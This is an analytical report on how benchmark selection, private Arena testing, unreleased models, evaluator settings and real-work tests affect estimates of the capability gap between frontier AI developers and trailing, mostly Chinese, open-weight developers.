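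A missing score is hard to interpret. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no published scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU or MATH-500, the two tests on which Indian models do best. The frontier developers had probably stopped reporting these tests because their models score near the maximum, but cost or marketing could also explain an omission. Treating the missing scores as a weakness would make the gap between Indian and frontier developers look smaller than it is, while excluding both tests would remove the Indian models' best results from the comparison.

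Selective reports still contain useful information. Lin and Lin predicted models' rankings on withheld benchmarks slightly better when they added the rest of the reported scores to a suite of ten benchmarks, with the correlation rising from 0.80 to 0.84. But developers had also reported the withheld scores, so this check can't detect a bias that affects all the scores a developer publishes.

Ho and colleagues found little evidence that developers were gaming benchmarks. They compared nine recent benchmarks that at least one of eight large developers had reported with ten that none of them had. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to two to three months of progress, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large. This gives some reassurance about the overall level of scores, but less about the gaps between developers,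 because the 0.12 units is an average over all models and one company could have gained much more than another. The researchers also classified whole benchmarks, not individual scores, so they could easily have missed a developer that left out its own bad results.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selective reporting comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores similar to Elo ratings. Willison observed that investors were using these scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment.

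Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on two million of these contests. They found that some developers tested several versions of a model privately and published only the best result. They counted 27 private models that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, compared with ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta's total was 43 when they included the Arena's separate ranking for vision. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and they say that their experience of submitting its models prompted the study.

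To see how much a second entry could help, researchers submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer that publishes only its best score benefits from this noise. The margins were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of roughly 11. The best score among 27 identical models will on average be two standard errors, or about 21 points, too high.

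The two sides also disagree about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues put the gain at about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Both figures come from a simulation, and LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread of the models' abilities arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes each.

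A separate analysis supports LMArena's figure for well-tested models. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) estimates that choosing the best of 27 adds 45 points when the typical model has 163 votes, but only about 10 when it has 3,464. The advantage from luck therefore shrinks after the first days of a test.

These estimates don't count real differences between versions. If one version is better and the developer releases it, its higher score is deserved. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is good. For Llama 4, however, Meta's entry on the Arena differed from the model it released, so the score was for a model that people couldn't download. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said in an interview that the results "were fudged a little bit". According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026),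 he added that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

Private testing did not consistently favor trailing developers. Meta was behind the frontier at the time, so any advantage made it look closer to Google and OpenAI. Google was one of the leaders, and its ten private models could only have widened its lead over small companies and universities. LMArena says any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that large companies submit more because they build more. By its count, Cohere had tested nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Even under the same rules, though, a developer with only one model to enter benefits less than a developer with several.

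Large developers also collected more of the Arena's data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena points out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions scored by an AI judge, so the gain on the live site could be quite different.

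In its reply, LMArena said it planned to state explicitly that every developer may test multiple versions and to mark which models it had retired. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena would also label the published score "provisional" until the released model had received 2,000 new votes. The limit of ten is lenient, because the score of the best of ten identical models is on average 1.5 standard errors too high, about three-quarters of the advantage from testing 27. If the old votes still count toward the score, the new ones reduce the bias without removing it. For example, adding 2,000 new votes to 2,000 old ones would halve it.

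### How many hidden attempts a lead can survive

Outsiders rarely know how many versions a developer tried. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how many hidden attempts it would take to make chance a plausible explanation for a published lead.

Versions of one model tend to get the same questions wrong, so their scores rise and fall together. The more similar the versions are, the fewer chances they offer of an unusually lucky result. Yang and Chen calculate that 27 related versions are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones. To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, a lead must be about 1.6 standard errors with a single version and about 2.9 with 27 independent versions.

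They applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. Of 394 leads over the next-ranked model from another developer, 391 were too small to rule out chance even if nobody had tested hidden versions. The top model led by 2.6 standard errors. In the simplest form of the calculation, that lead could still be large enough to rule out chance with 13 to 17 hidden versions, but not with 27.

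For models ranked next to each other, ordinary noise is usually a bigger problem than hidden testing. For large gaps, luck in testing hardly matters. CAISI measured a gap of 460 points between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is more than 20 standard errors, so nobody could produce a gap that large by picking the luckiest of 27 versions. A biased choice of benchmarks still could, because its effect doesn't depend on luck.

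### Who supplied the scores

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 publicly reported results for 5,816 models. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. Where several organizations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases.

Readers usually can't find out why such scores differ. The limit on answer length was missing from 95.6% of the records, and the randomness setting from 93.9%. For 180 pairs that both the developer and an outsider had tested, outsiders documented 16.6% of the basic settings on average and developers documented none. Some of this information may exist in documents that the researchers' software didn't capture, but a reader comparing two developers from a typical collection of scores won't have it either.

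The comparison of open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks came with an audit of its sources to check whether a single independent evaluator had run every model in a comparable way. Claude Opus 4.7 researched each benchmark on the web and wrote the audit, with light human editing.

| Source of the scores | Public benchmarks | Private benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| One independent evaluator, comparable settings | GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME | WeirdML, SimpleBench, METR time horizons |
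| Mostly independent, with a significant caveat | Aider Polyglot, Humanity's Last Exam | FrontierMath, FrontierMath Tier 4, FictionLiveBench, ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 |
| Largely from developers or other submitters, or not comparable | GSM8K, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, Terminal-Bench | None |

Only six of the 17 passed without a caveat, and all four failures were public. Developers reported about 70% of the GSM8K scores themselves. Outside evaluators ran the official ranking for Humanity's Last Exam, but the audit lists the open-weight models' scores as self-reported.

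Differences in who ran the tests could also explain the shorter lag on public tests. If trailing developers chose favorable settings for their own public scores while outsiders ran the private tests, the public lag would be shorter even if no model had trained on the questions. A fairer comparison would use only the six benchmarks in the top row, but it would have little data, and its public and private tests would still cover different subjects.

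### Models missing from the comparison

Published lags are based on models that evaluators could test. CAISI's chart covers only the most capable "publicly released" American and Chinese models. Frontier developers often have stronger systems that they release later or not at all. Epoch AI lists one such system, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician from May 2026, as "Unreleased" and gives it no score on its capabilities index.

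The gap between released models and the gap between developers are therefore different quantities. For any given level of capability:

lag between developers = lag between released models + leader's delay − follower's delay

A delay here is the time between building a model of a given capability level and releasing one. Suppose a follower releases a model four months after the leader released its equal. If the leader had held its model back for three months and the follower for one, the follower built its model six months after the leader. If both had waited equally long, the gap between building the models would also be four months.

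Outsiders seldom know how long either a leading or a trailing developer waits before releasing a model. A trailing developer probably has more reason to release quickly, because its model loses value each time a leader releases a better one. If so, public comparisons understate the leaders' advantage. But an unreleased system isn't necessarily better at everything, and a research tool for mathematicians isn't evidence that Google had an equally large hidden lead in law or office work.

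Customers can ignore unreleased models because they can't buy them. But an official who worries about what a company could do with its best system, such as speeding up its own research, needs to know how far developers lag behind one another when unreleased models are included.

Some models from trailing developers are also missing from benchmark data, usually because no independent evaluator has tested them. This can make the measured gap much longer. If Epoch hadn't tested Kimi K2.5, and GLM-5.1 had been the next open-weight model to pass OpenAI's o3, the measured time to match o3 would have been 356 days instead of 286.

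Comparing open-weight with closed models leaves out some trailing developers' models even when evaluators have tested them. Alibaba offered Qwen 3.6 Plus through a service without releasing its weights, so an open-weight ranking excludes it. It scored slightly below the best open-weight models at the time, so leaving it out did not change the measured lag. If Alibaba kept a much stronger model closed, the open-weight lag would overstate how far behind the company was.

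### What the remedies leave unsolved

An evaluator can commit to a set of benchmarks before seeing any results, as CAISI did. That would prevent it from running twenty benchmarks and reporting only the best five. This practice is still rare. Reuel and colleagues found no link to a registered plan in the records of any of the 635 benchmarks they collected. A suite fixed in advance still can't be neutral, because whoever chooses it may already know which models do well on which kinds of test. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) repeatedly assembled tests of 1,000 questions using four different rules for the mix of subjects. Changing the mix changed models' ranks and sometimes reversed which of two models looked better.

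Comparing models only on benchmarks that several rival developers have chosen limits any one developer's influence over the selection. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) selected benchmarks to audit this way, keeping those that appeared in at least two of five launch reports from American and Chinese developers. This method excludes benchmarks that only one company favors, along with any that all the companies would prefer not to report.

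Singh and colleagues want the Arena to reveal hidden attempts by permanently publishing every score, including those of private versions. They would also limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time, but a company could still test three versions, then three more. The Arena also couldn't count versions that a company had already compared on its own copy of a similar test. Yang and Chen suggest that developers disclose how many candidates they tried, but note that a declared number doesn't prove how the developer chose them. They also suggest confirming the winner on new data, which removes the advantage from luck even if nobody knows how many attempts there were.

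Independent reruns take the choice of rivals and settings away from developers, and they test the version that customers get. But they reintroduce the problems of harnesses and hosting, and the evaluator may have ties to a developer. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, and *The Benchmark Trap* reports that OpenAI and the benchmark's creator agreed to keep their partnership secret until OpenAI announced o3.

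Outsiders can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. Epoch's table includes results for "pre-release" versions of GPT-5.5, so this does happen, but the developer still decides which models to show and when.

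## Whether score gaps carry over to real work

The gap between two models' benchmark scores can differ from the gap a customer sees, even when the scores are accurate, comparable and free of contamination. Some work is so easy for current models that a higher score makes no difference. In other work, a small difference in reliability decides whether a model finishes the job.

### Work that both models can do

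The food delivery company DoorDash uses both a trailing developer's model and a frontier model. According to Startmag, co-founder Andy Fang said the company gives "lower-level work" to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and reserves Anthropic's Claude Fable for harder tasks.

Many tasks need only a fixed level of ability. Two models above that level do the task equally well, even if their benchmark scores are far apart. But even a small score gap can matter a lot when only one of the models reaches that level.

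Few tasks have a perfectly sharp threshold, because capable models still make occasional mistakes. The threshold depends on how much harm a mistake does as well as how hard the task is. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the rental platform Airbnb uses a customized version of Alibaba's Qwen to summarize roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Suppose one model wrote an acceptable summary 95% of the time and another 99.6% of the time. CAISI's ratings imply a gap of this size between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 on easy tasks. The weaker model would write 11,500 more bad summaries a day. It would still be good enough if support staff could ignore a bad summary, but probably not if each one led to a wrong refund.

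### Small errors in long tasks

Suppose a task has 50 steps and a single wrong step ruins it. A model that gets 99% of steps right finishes about 61% of such tasks (0.99^50), while a model that gets 97% right finishes about 22% (0.97^50). A 2-point gap in steps done correctly therefore becomes a 39-point gap in tasks finished.

The two models would finish 90% and 74% of 10-step tasks, but only 13% and 0.2% of 200-step tasks. The gap in percentage points shrinks again on the 200-step tasks, even though the better model is about 60 times as likely to succeed. Because the better model makes a third as many errors, it can handle tasks three times as long at the same success rate.

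This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a model never recovers from one. But agents can run tests, notice a failure and go back. The table shows the results for the 50-step task if each model corrects some of its errors.

| Errors the 99% model corrects | Errors the 97% model corrects | 99% model finishes | 97% model finishes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 61% | 22% | 39 points |
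| 80% | 80% | 90% | 74% | 16 points |
| 90% | 50% | 95% | 47% | 48 points |
| 70% | 95% | 86% | 93% | −7 points |

Self-correction narrows the gap if both models are equally good at it, and widens it if the stronger model is much better at it. In the last row, it reverses the order of the two models. A benchmark of short questions gives little information about this skill.

An agent's errors on the steps of a task aren't independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each step carried the same small, independent risk of failure, tasks of similar length would have similar success rates. It seems more likely that some tasks contain a step the model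 can't do.

Retries therefore help less than *Some (over) simplified explanation to the METR anthropic article*, a LessWrong post, suggests. The post treats attempts as independent and finds that two runs of a Chinese model usually match one run of its American rival on METR's tasks. With GPT-5's pattern, and a 50% chance of success per attempt on the third of tasks with mixed results, a second try would raise the overall success rate only from 50% to 58%.

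Outside software, task length may not predict failure. The Remote Labor Index is a set of real freelance projects such as floor plans, animations and jewelry designs. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that models are no less successful on projects that took professionals longer. Models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. The 50-step example is therefore a reasonable warning about long chains of dependent actions, but it doesn't apply to every job that takes a person a long time.

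### Code that maintainers would merge

SWE-bench Verified uses automatic tests to judge a bug fix, but the maintainers of a real project also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves everything else working. In the March review mentioned earlier, METR had the four maintainers judge 296 AI-written changes to three projects without knowing who or what had written them.

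The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR counted 68% as a full score, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24 points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the tests.

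All five models came from Anthropic or OpenAI, so the study can't show whether trailing developers lose more than frontier developers under human review. But METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models, which shows that test scores can fail to reflect a difference between two developers.

The study also has weak evidence that the gap between models may be smaller in accepted work than on SWE-bench. Maintainers' scores rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, so if a trailing model resembled a frontier model from a year earlier, its gap to the frontier would be about 10 points smaller in accepted work. But the estimate has a standard error of 5.5 points, and when METR used only models that were the best at their release, the difference fell to 4 points with a standard error of 12. A trailing model may also have a different balance of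 skills from an old frontier model. The models had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of mergeable code that includes a trailing developer. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the test's 150 private tasks and the rules for marking them. A code change scores zero if it has a fault that would make the maintainer refuse to merge it. The paper reports results for all 150 tasks, the hardest 100 and the hardest 50. Subtracting each set from the next larger one gives approximate scores for the easiest 50 tasks and the middle 50, if each model did best at the same effort setting on all three sets.

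| Tasks | Kimi K2.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest 50 | 79% | 87% | 8 points |
| Middle 50 | 28% | 55% | 27 points |
| Hardest 50 | 4% | 13% | 10 points |

This roughly fits the threshold argument. Kimi can do most of the easy tasks, so the gap there is small. The models differ most on tasks that Opus can often do but Kimi can't, and both fail nearly all the hardest ones. Each group has 50 tasks, so the 8-point gap on the easy ones could be partly chance.

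The scores combine correctness with quality, so they don't show how much of Kimi's deficit a test of correctness alone would have missed. The publisher, Cognition, sells a coding agent. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, has since released two stronger models. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes a newer version of the test with 132 tasks. That version gives every mergeable change at least 70%, so its scores aren't directly comparable with these.

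### Paid and professional work

In the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators judge whether a client would accept an AI's work in place of a professional's. Claude Fable 5 met this standard on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The published comparison includes no model from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba or Z.ai, so it can't measure how far behind they are. Some of Fable 5's lead may come from its larger budget, because the researchers allowed it $150 per project and the other two $50, although its tokens also cost more.

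The same researchers tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge, which they adjusted until it matched human verdicts on four older systems. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's. Both rates were more than twice the human figures, and the gap between the two systems was smaller than the humans had found. One of GPT-5.5's bathroom designs included an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude. A judge that doesn't open the 3D file could easily miss how crude the model is.

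The main office-work tests that cover trailing developers rely on AI judges. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses assignments that OpenAI collected from 44 occupations. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with an Elo rating of 1866, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has 1856. A 10-point lead means that the judge should rate Opus's work higher about 51% of the time. Each rating has a margin of error of more than 25 points, so there is no detectable gap between the two models on this test.

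Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* describes a private test with 91 tasks from four simulated multi-week projects. Each project includes many files, and the model has to find the relevant facts in them before it writes a spreadsheet, memo or presentation. Kimi scored 1672, well below Opus 5.5 at 1796. The two tests combine their results differently, so the table also includes an older Anthropic model so that readers can check whether Briefcase spreads all the models further apart.

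| Model | Points behind Opus 5.5 on GDPval-AA | Points behind Opus 5.5 on AA-Briefcase |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 10 | 124 |
| Alibaba's Qwen4 Max | 57 | 111 |
| Meta's Muse Wonder Full | 9 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 136 | 143 |

Opus 5 is about equally far behind on both tests, but the three models from trailing developers are much further behind on Briefcase. This is good evidence that their position on short assignments doesn't carry over fully to larger projects, but it doesn't establish why. Trailing developers may have prepared better for GDPval's kind of task, since Briefcase is private, or their models may struggle to handle thousands of unfamiliar files. Mistakes can't accumulate from one week of a project to the next, because models start each task without their own earlier work.

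Vals AI has measured more specialized work. Gradient reports that three models were almost level on Vals AI's overall index in July, with 75.1% for Claude Fable 5, 74.8% for Opus 5 and 74.7% for Kimi K3. K3 nearly matched Fable on questions about 200-page credit agreements, with 71.6% against 71.8%. But on legal research, K3 scored 44.2% and Opus 5 scored 55.3%. Opus also came first in medical coding (assigning billing codes to treatments), where K3 was 18th of 76 models, and in mortgage tax, where K3 was 33rd of 90.

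K3's 11-point deficit in legal research is strong evidence that its near-tie on the overall index didn't extend to that work. The ranks are harder to interpret, because a model can rank 33rd and be only slightly behind if many scores are close together. Gradient also cites K3's accuracy on factual questions, which was 38% in law and 70% in software engineering. But it compares K3 with Fable's 61% across all subjects, which doesn't show how large the gap in law is.

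All these professional tests leave out much of ordinary work. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three of them, including GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect progress on the tests to come with greater usefulness in real work, but note that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. An employee often has to work out what the task is, or remember what a colleague said last month. There is little basis for saying whether the gap between developers widens or narrows in such work.

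### Long tasks and the reports of users

METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes half the time, should be useful for measuring the gap on long work, but METR has measured few open-weight models. In 2025, METR found that DeepSeek's mid-year models performed about as well as the frontier models of late 2024. As of its last update in May 2026, METR's public log listed only one more Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025.

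Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, which advocates open models, used METR's data to estimate a gap of 4.4 months in September. If Mozilla relied on the public measurements, the newest Chinese model in its data was ten months old, so the estimate is weak evidence about Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the frontier's horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a 4.4-month lag would mean that frontier models could handle tasks 2.3 times as long as the Chinese models could.

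Results inside companies suggest that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of tasks that models can complete in everyday research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This lowers estimates of what models can do, but it doesn't necessarily change the gap between developers. If a trailing model's horizon shrank by the same factor as the leader's, the leader would still manage tasks 2.3 times as long. Naam's comparison includes no trailing developers, so it can't show whether their horizons would shrink more.

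The most detailed account of how trailing models handle long tasks comes from users. Huxiu's *别再问追没追上* (roughly, "Stop asking whether they've caught up", June 2026) draws mainly on downloads, forum posts, bug reports and companies' disclosures, with benchmarks as supporting evidence. It concludes that Chinese models are close to Western ones on single questions, short pieces of code and Chinese documents. But on work that takes hours, involves many files or needs repeated tool use, users trusted Claude, GPT and Gemini more to avoid surprises.

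One user tried to use a Qwen model on a Mac to repeat a task that Claude Opus had completed. With a 32,000-token context window, the model lost information when it compressed its notes and lost track of its working folder. With a 128,000-token window, it finished the task in one go. In another case, the software around a Qwen model cut the number 50306 to 503 while passing it to a tool. Both failures are problems for users, but neither shows that the underlying model was less able.

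User reports are weak evidence about developers in general. People who post about failures aren't a random sample, and many of these users compared small models on home computers with the best closed models in data centers. The assessment reports lower confidence in its findings on opinion inside China, because private groups and company systems are hard to observe. It also predates Kimi K3. Still, its main pattern matches the Briefcase results and AISI's finding of longer lags on simulated networks than on narrow hacking tasks.

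### Adoption as evidence

Cloutier and colleagues reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue grew by more than $65 billion between the launch of its coding agent, Claude Code, and August. They wrote that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind that growth, whereas hardly anyone had used DeepSeek-R1 for valuable work in early 2025. Their claim about the two newer models is a judgment of what those models can do and does not show that customers have moved their spending.

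Some American companies have started using Chinese models. In November, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another House committee examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the uses as customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory. The committees wanted to warn about dependence on China, and three companies aren't a representative sample of American business. Even so, the companies' choices are evidence that Chinese models are good enough for some real work.

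They are much weaker evidence that the models are as good as frontier models. A company should choose the weaker model whenever the quality it gives up is worth less than the money it saves. In July, Fortune (2026) put the price of a million output tokens at $50 for Anthropic's Fable and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. At such prices, a customer could notice a large difference in quality and still switch. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency platform, halved its AI spending by moving more employees to Kimi and GLM, but that saving doesn't measure how well the models did the work.

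Customization is a separate reason, since a company can retrain an open-weight model on its own data and run it on its own servers. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Thomson Reuters had moved some document review from Claude to a model based on Qwen. The legal software company Harvey trained its own model on top of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and reported that it beat both K3 and American frontier systems. If Harvey's report is accurate, a company with enough legal data can overcome K3's weakness in legal research. But the result is self-reported and partly due to Harvey's training, so it isn't evidence that Moonshot has caught up in law.

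Distrust of Chinese developers usually reduces adoption of their models. A bank may avoid a Chinese model for security reasons even if the model would do the job well, so low adoption doesn't prove low ability. Airbnb reduces the security risk by running Qwen on servers in the United States. The committees also found that American developers offered no open-weight alternative with the same combination of price and performance, so some companies may have picked a Chinese model because they wanted an open one.

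Better products can widen the practical gap between developers even when their models are equally capable. Cloutier and colleagues preferred Fable 5 to Kimi K3 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 scored higher on their own set of benchmarks. They attributed this to Anthropic's better products and to benchmarks being an imperfect guide to real work. They also found GPT-5.2 less pleasant to use than Claude Opus 4.5, despite its higher score, partly because OpenAI's coding tool was cruder at the time.

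Neither revenue nor usage measures adoption well. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so revenue figures miss their use of Chinese models. Token counts can overstate adoption. In mid-July, the five most-used models in one developer ranking were all Chinese, but a token used to sort support messages counts as much as one used on a difficult design. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, but together they could still be a small part of its AI budget.

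It would be a better sign of equal ability if customers chose a trailing developer's unmodified model for hard work at about the same price as the leader's, but they didn't do that in any of these cases.

### Which way the gap moves

The directions in the table are relative to the gap on general indexes. More than one kind of evidence supports the first and third rows, while the others rest on a single test or on reports that are hard to check.

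| Kind of work | Evidence on trailing developers | Direction of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Routine support, summaries and document extraction | Adoption; Vals AI's credit-agreement test | Shrinks, often to almost nothing |
| Short office assignments | GDPval-AA | Shrinks |
| Office projects and agent tasks with many files or steps | AA-Briefcase; user reports | Grows |
| Legal research | Vals AI | Grows, though customization may offset it |
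| Code that maintainers would merge | FrontierCode, for Kimi K2.6 | Small on easy tasks and large on harder ones |
| Freelance design, video and audio | None in the Remote Labor Index comparison | Unknown |

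## Evidence that would separate a real gap from an artefact

Most of the evidence so far fits more than one explanation. If a trailing developer's model does badly on private tests, its public scores may be inflated, the evaluator may have used a faulty host, or the private tests may cover subjects the model is weak in. To find out which, a researcher has to change one of these things and hold the others fixed.

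### A matched fresh test

Suppose the leader scores 90% on a public test of 500 questions and the follower scores 86%. An evaluator writes 500 new questions to the same specification, keeps them private, and runs both models on them with the same hosts, harness and settings as before. The leader now scores 86% and the follower 74%.

| Version | Leader | Follower | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
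|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 90% | 86% | 4 | 0.38 |
| New | 86% | 74% | 12 | 0.77 |
| New, if the questions were only harder | 86% | 81% | 5 | 0.38 |

The gap triples in points but only doubles in log-odds. Log-odds are the better measure because scores bunch together near the top of the scale, so a harder test can widen a gap in points even if neither developer has overfitted. If the new questions were only harder and lowered both models' log-odds equally, the leader's fall from 90% to 86% would go with a fall from 86% to 81% for the follower, and the gap would grow to 5 points. Harder questions alone can't explain a 12-point gap, because a gap of 0.38 log-odds is never more than about 9.5 points, which it reaches when the models score about 55% and 45%.

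The new version might also separate all models more sharply, which would widen gaps even in log-odds. The evaluator can check this with control models too old to have been prepared for either version. Suppose two of them score 60% and 50% on the public version, and 50% and 31% on the new one. Their gap has doubled in log-odds too, so the follower's fall is no evidence of overfitting. If the controls' gap stays the same in log-odds, the follower probably gained more from preparation than the leader did.

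Models that predate a public test are usually much weaker than current ones, so evaluators can also use people as controls, as in the GSM1k study. If people find the two versions equally hard, preparation added 4 points to the leader's public score and 12 to the follower's. If people's scores drop as much as the leader's did, preparation helped only the follower, by about 5 points. People are imperfect controls because a new version may contain more material, such as diagrams, that people find easy and models find hard.

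An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by writing 1,000 questions at once, publishing a random half and keeping the rest. The halves are then equally hard, apart from chance. With 500 questions per version, the widening of 0.39 log-odds has a standard error of about 0.26, so it could still be luck. The widening would reach two standard errors with nearly 900 questions per version, or perhaps half as many if the analyst compares the two models question by question.

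If trailing developers inflate their scores more, the log-odds gap should widen on the new version more than it does for the controls. If the cause is a bad host or an unsuitable harness, the trailing developer's model should do just as badly on the public version in the same set-up, so the gap should stay about the same. If there is no single distance between developers, the gaps should differ between subjects but remain within each subject when the questions change.

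*OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, lets a model check its work on visible development cases, then tests its solution on hidden ones. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 35 points higher on the development cases than on the hidden ones, about twice the median difference for the other 13 models. In one task, which involved turning drawings into 3D models of machine parts, it rebuilt both example parts perfectly but scored 0.14 out of 1 on a similar flange and zero on a similar bracket. Here the model overfitted during the test, which is different from a developer overfitting in training. Still, a ranking by development scores would have put it fifth instead of eighth, and Google is not a trailing developer.

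### Equal preparation

A matched test like GSM1k can't detect preparation for a type of task. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues controlled for such preparation on MMLU and GSM8K by giving every model the same task-specific training before the test.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the method to 61 open-weight models and 24 benchmarks. They trained a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, then compared the benchmarks' rankings of the models using Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.52 without the extra training and 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average put 24% of pairs in opposite orders without the training and 12% with it.

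The training also raised the share of variance explained by the first principal component from 70% to 86%. Some apparent specialization may therefore be unequal practice, which counts against the view that no single distance exists. But the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and a general factor looks strong across such a wide range. Zhang and colleagues also excluded six benchmarks on which the training gave odd results, such as no improvement for over a fifth of the models. Excluding them may have made the remaining benchmarks agree more.

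If a trailing developer's score depends more on prior practice than the leader's does, the leader's advantage should grow once both models have practiced the task. If the trailing model catches up instead, it was probably less familiar with the task, and the ordinary test understated what it could learn to do.

This is hard to test on closed models, because some companies don't easily allow customers to train them further. Others allow it but run the training on their own servers, perhaps by different methods, so an outsider couldn't be sure that the models had been prepared equally.

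Equal preparation also measures how good a model becomes after adaptation, rather than how good it is when a customer first uses it. That is the right measure for a company like Harvey, which trained its own legal model on top of Kimi K3. For someone who plans to use a model unchanged, the right measure is the ordinary score, including whatever the developer's practice added to it.

The choice of practice material can also affect the result. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* reports that one small model's accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on which of four training sets it used. The paper proposes training a model on one solved example, then on the test questions without their answers, rewarding whichever answer most of its attempts agree on. Specialized versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math led the base model by an average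 of 27 points, but nearly all of that lead disappeared after this training. Versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage, which suggests that distillation can pass on real skill as well as familiarity with a test.

### Newly written contests

Mathematics contests provide new questions every year. MathArena, a project run mainly by researchers at ETH Zurich, began by testing models on them. *MathArena* (2025) covered 162 problems from seven contests and confirmed that contamination had affected earlier benchmarks.

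*Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) explains that the project has moved to research mathematics because the leading models now score close to 100% on many school contests. The project's ArXivMath test draws questions from new research papers, usually every month. The models work in the coding harnesses their developers recommend, without internet access. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

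| Model | August 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.5% | 91.5% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.0% | 82.1% | 79.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.5% | 87.7% | 83.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.9% | 64.2% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 43.9% | 45.3% | 38.3% |

Dekoninck and colleagues place Kimi K3.1 Pro four to six months behind the frontier across all of MathArena's current tests. When Moonshot released the weights, the model was about two months behind on the general index that Raschka used. Inflated public scores would produce this difference, but so would a weakness in research mathematics, and Kimi is also poor at research physics.

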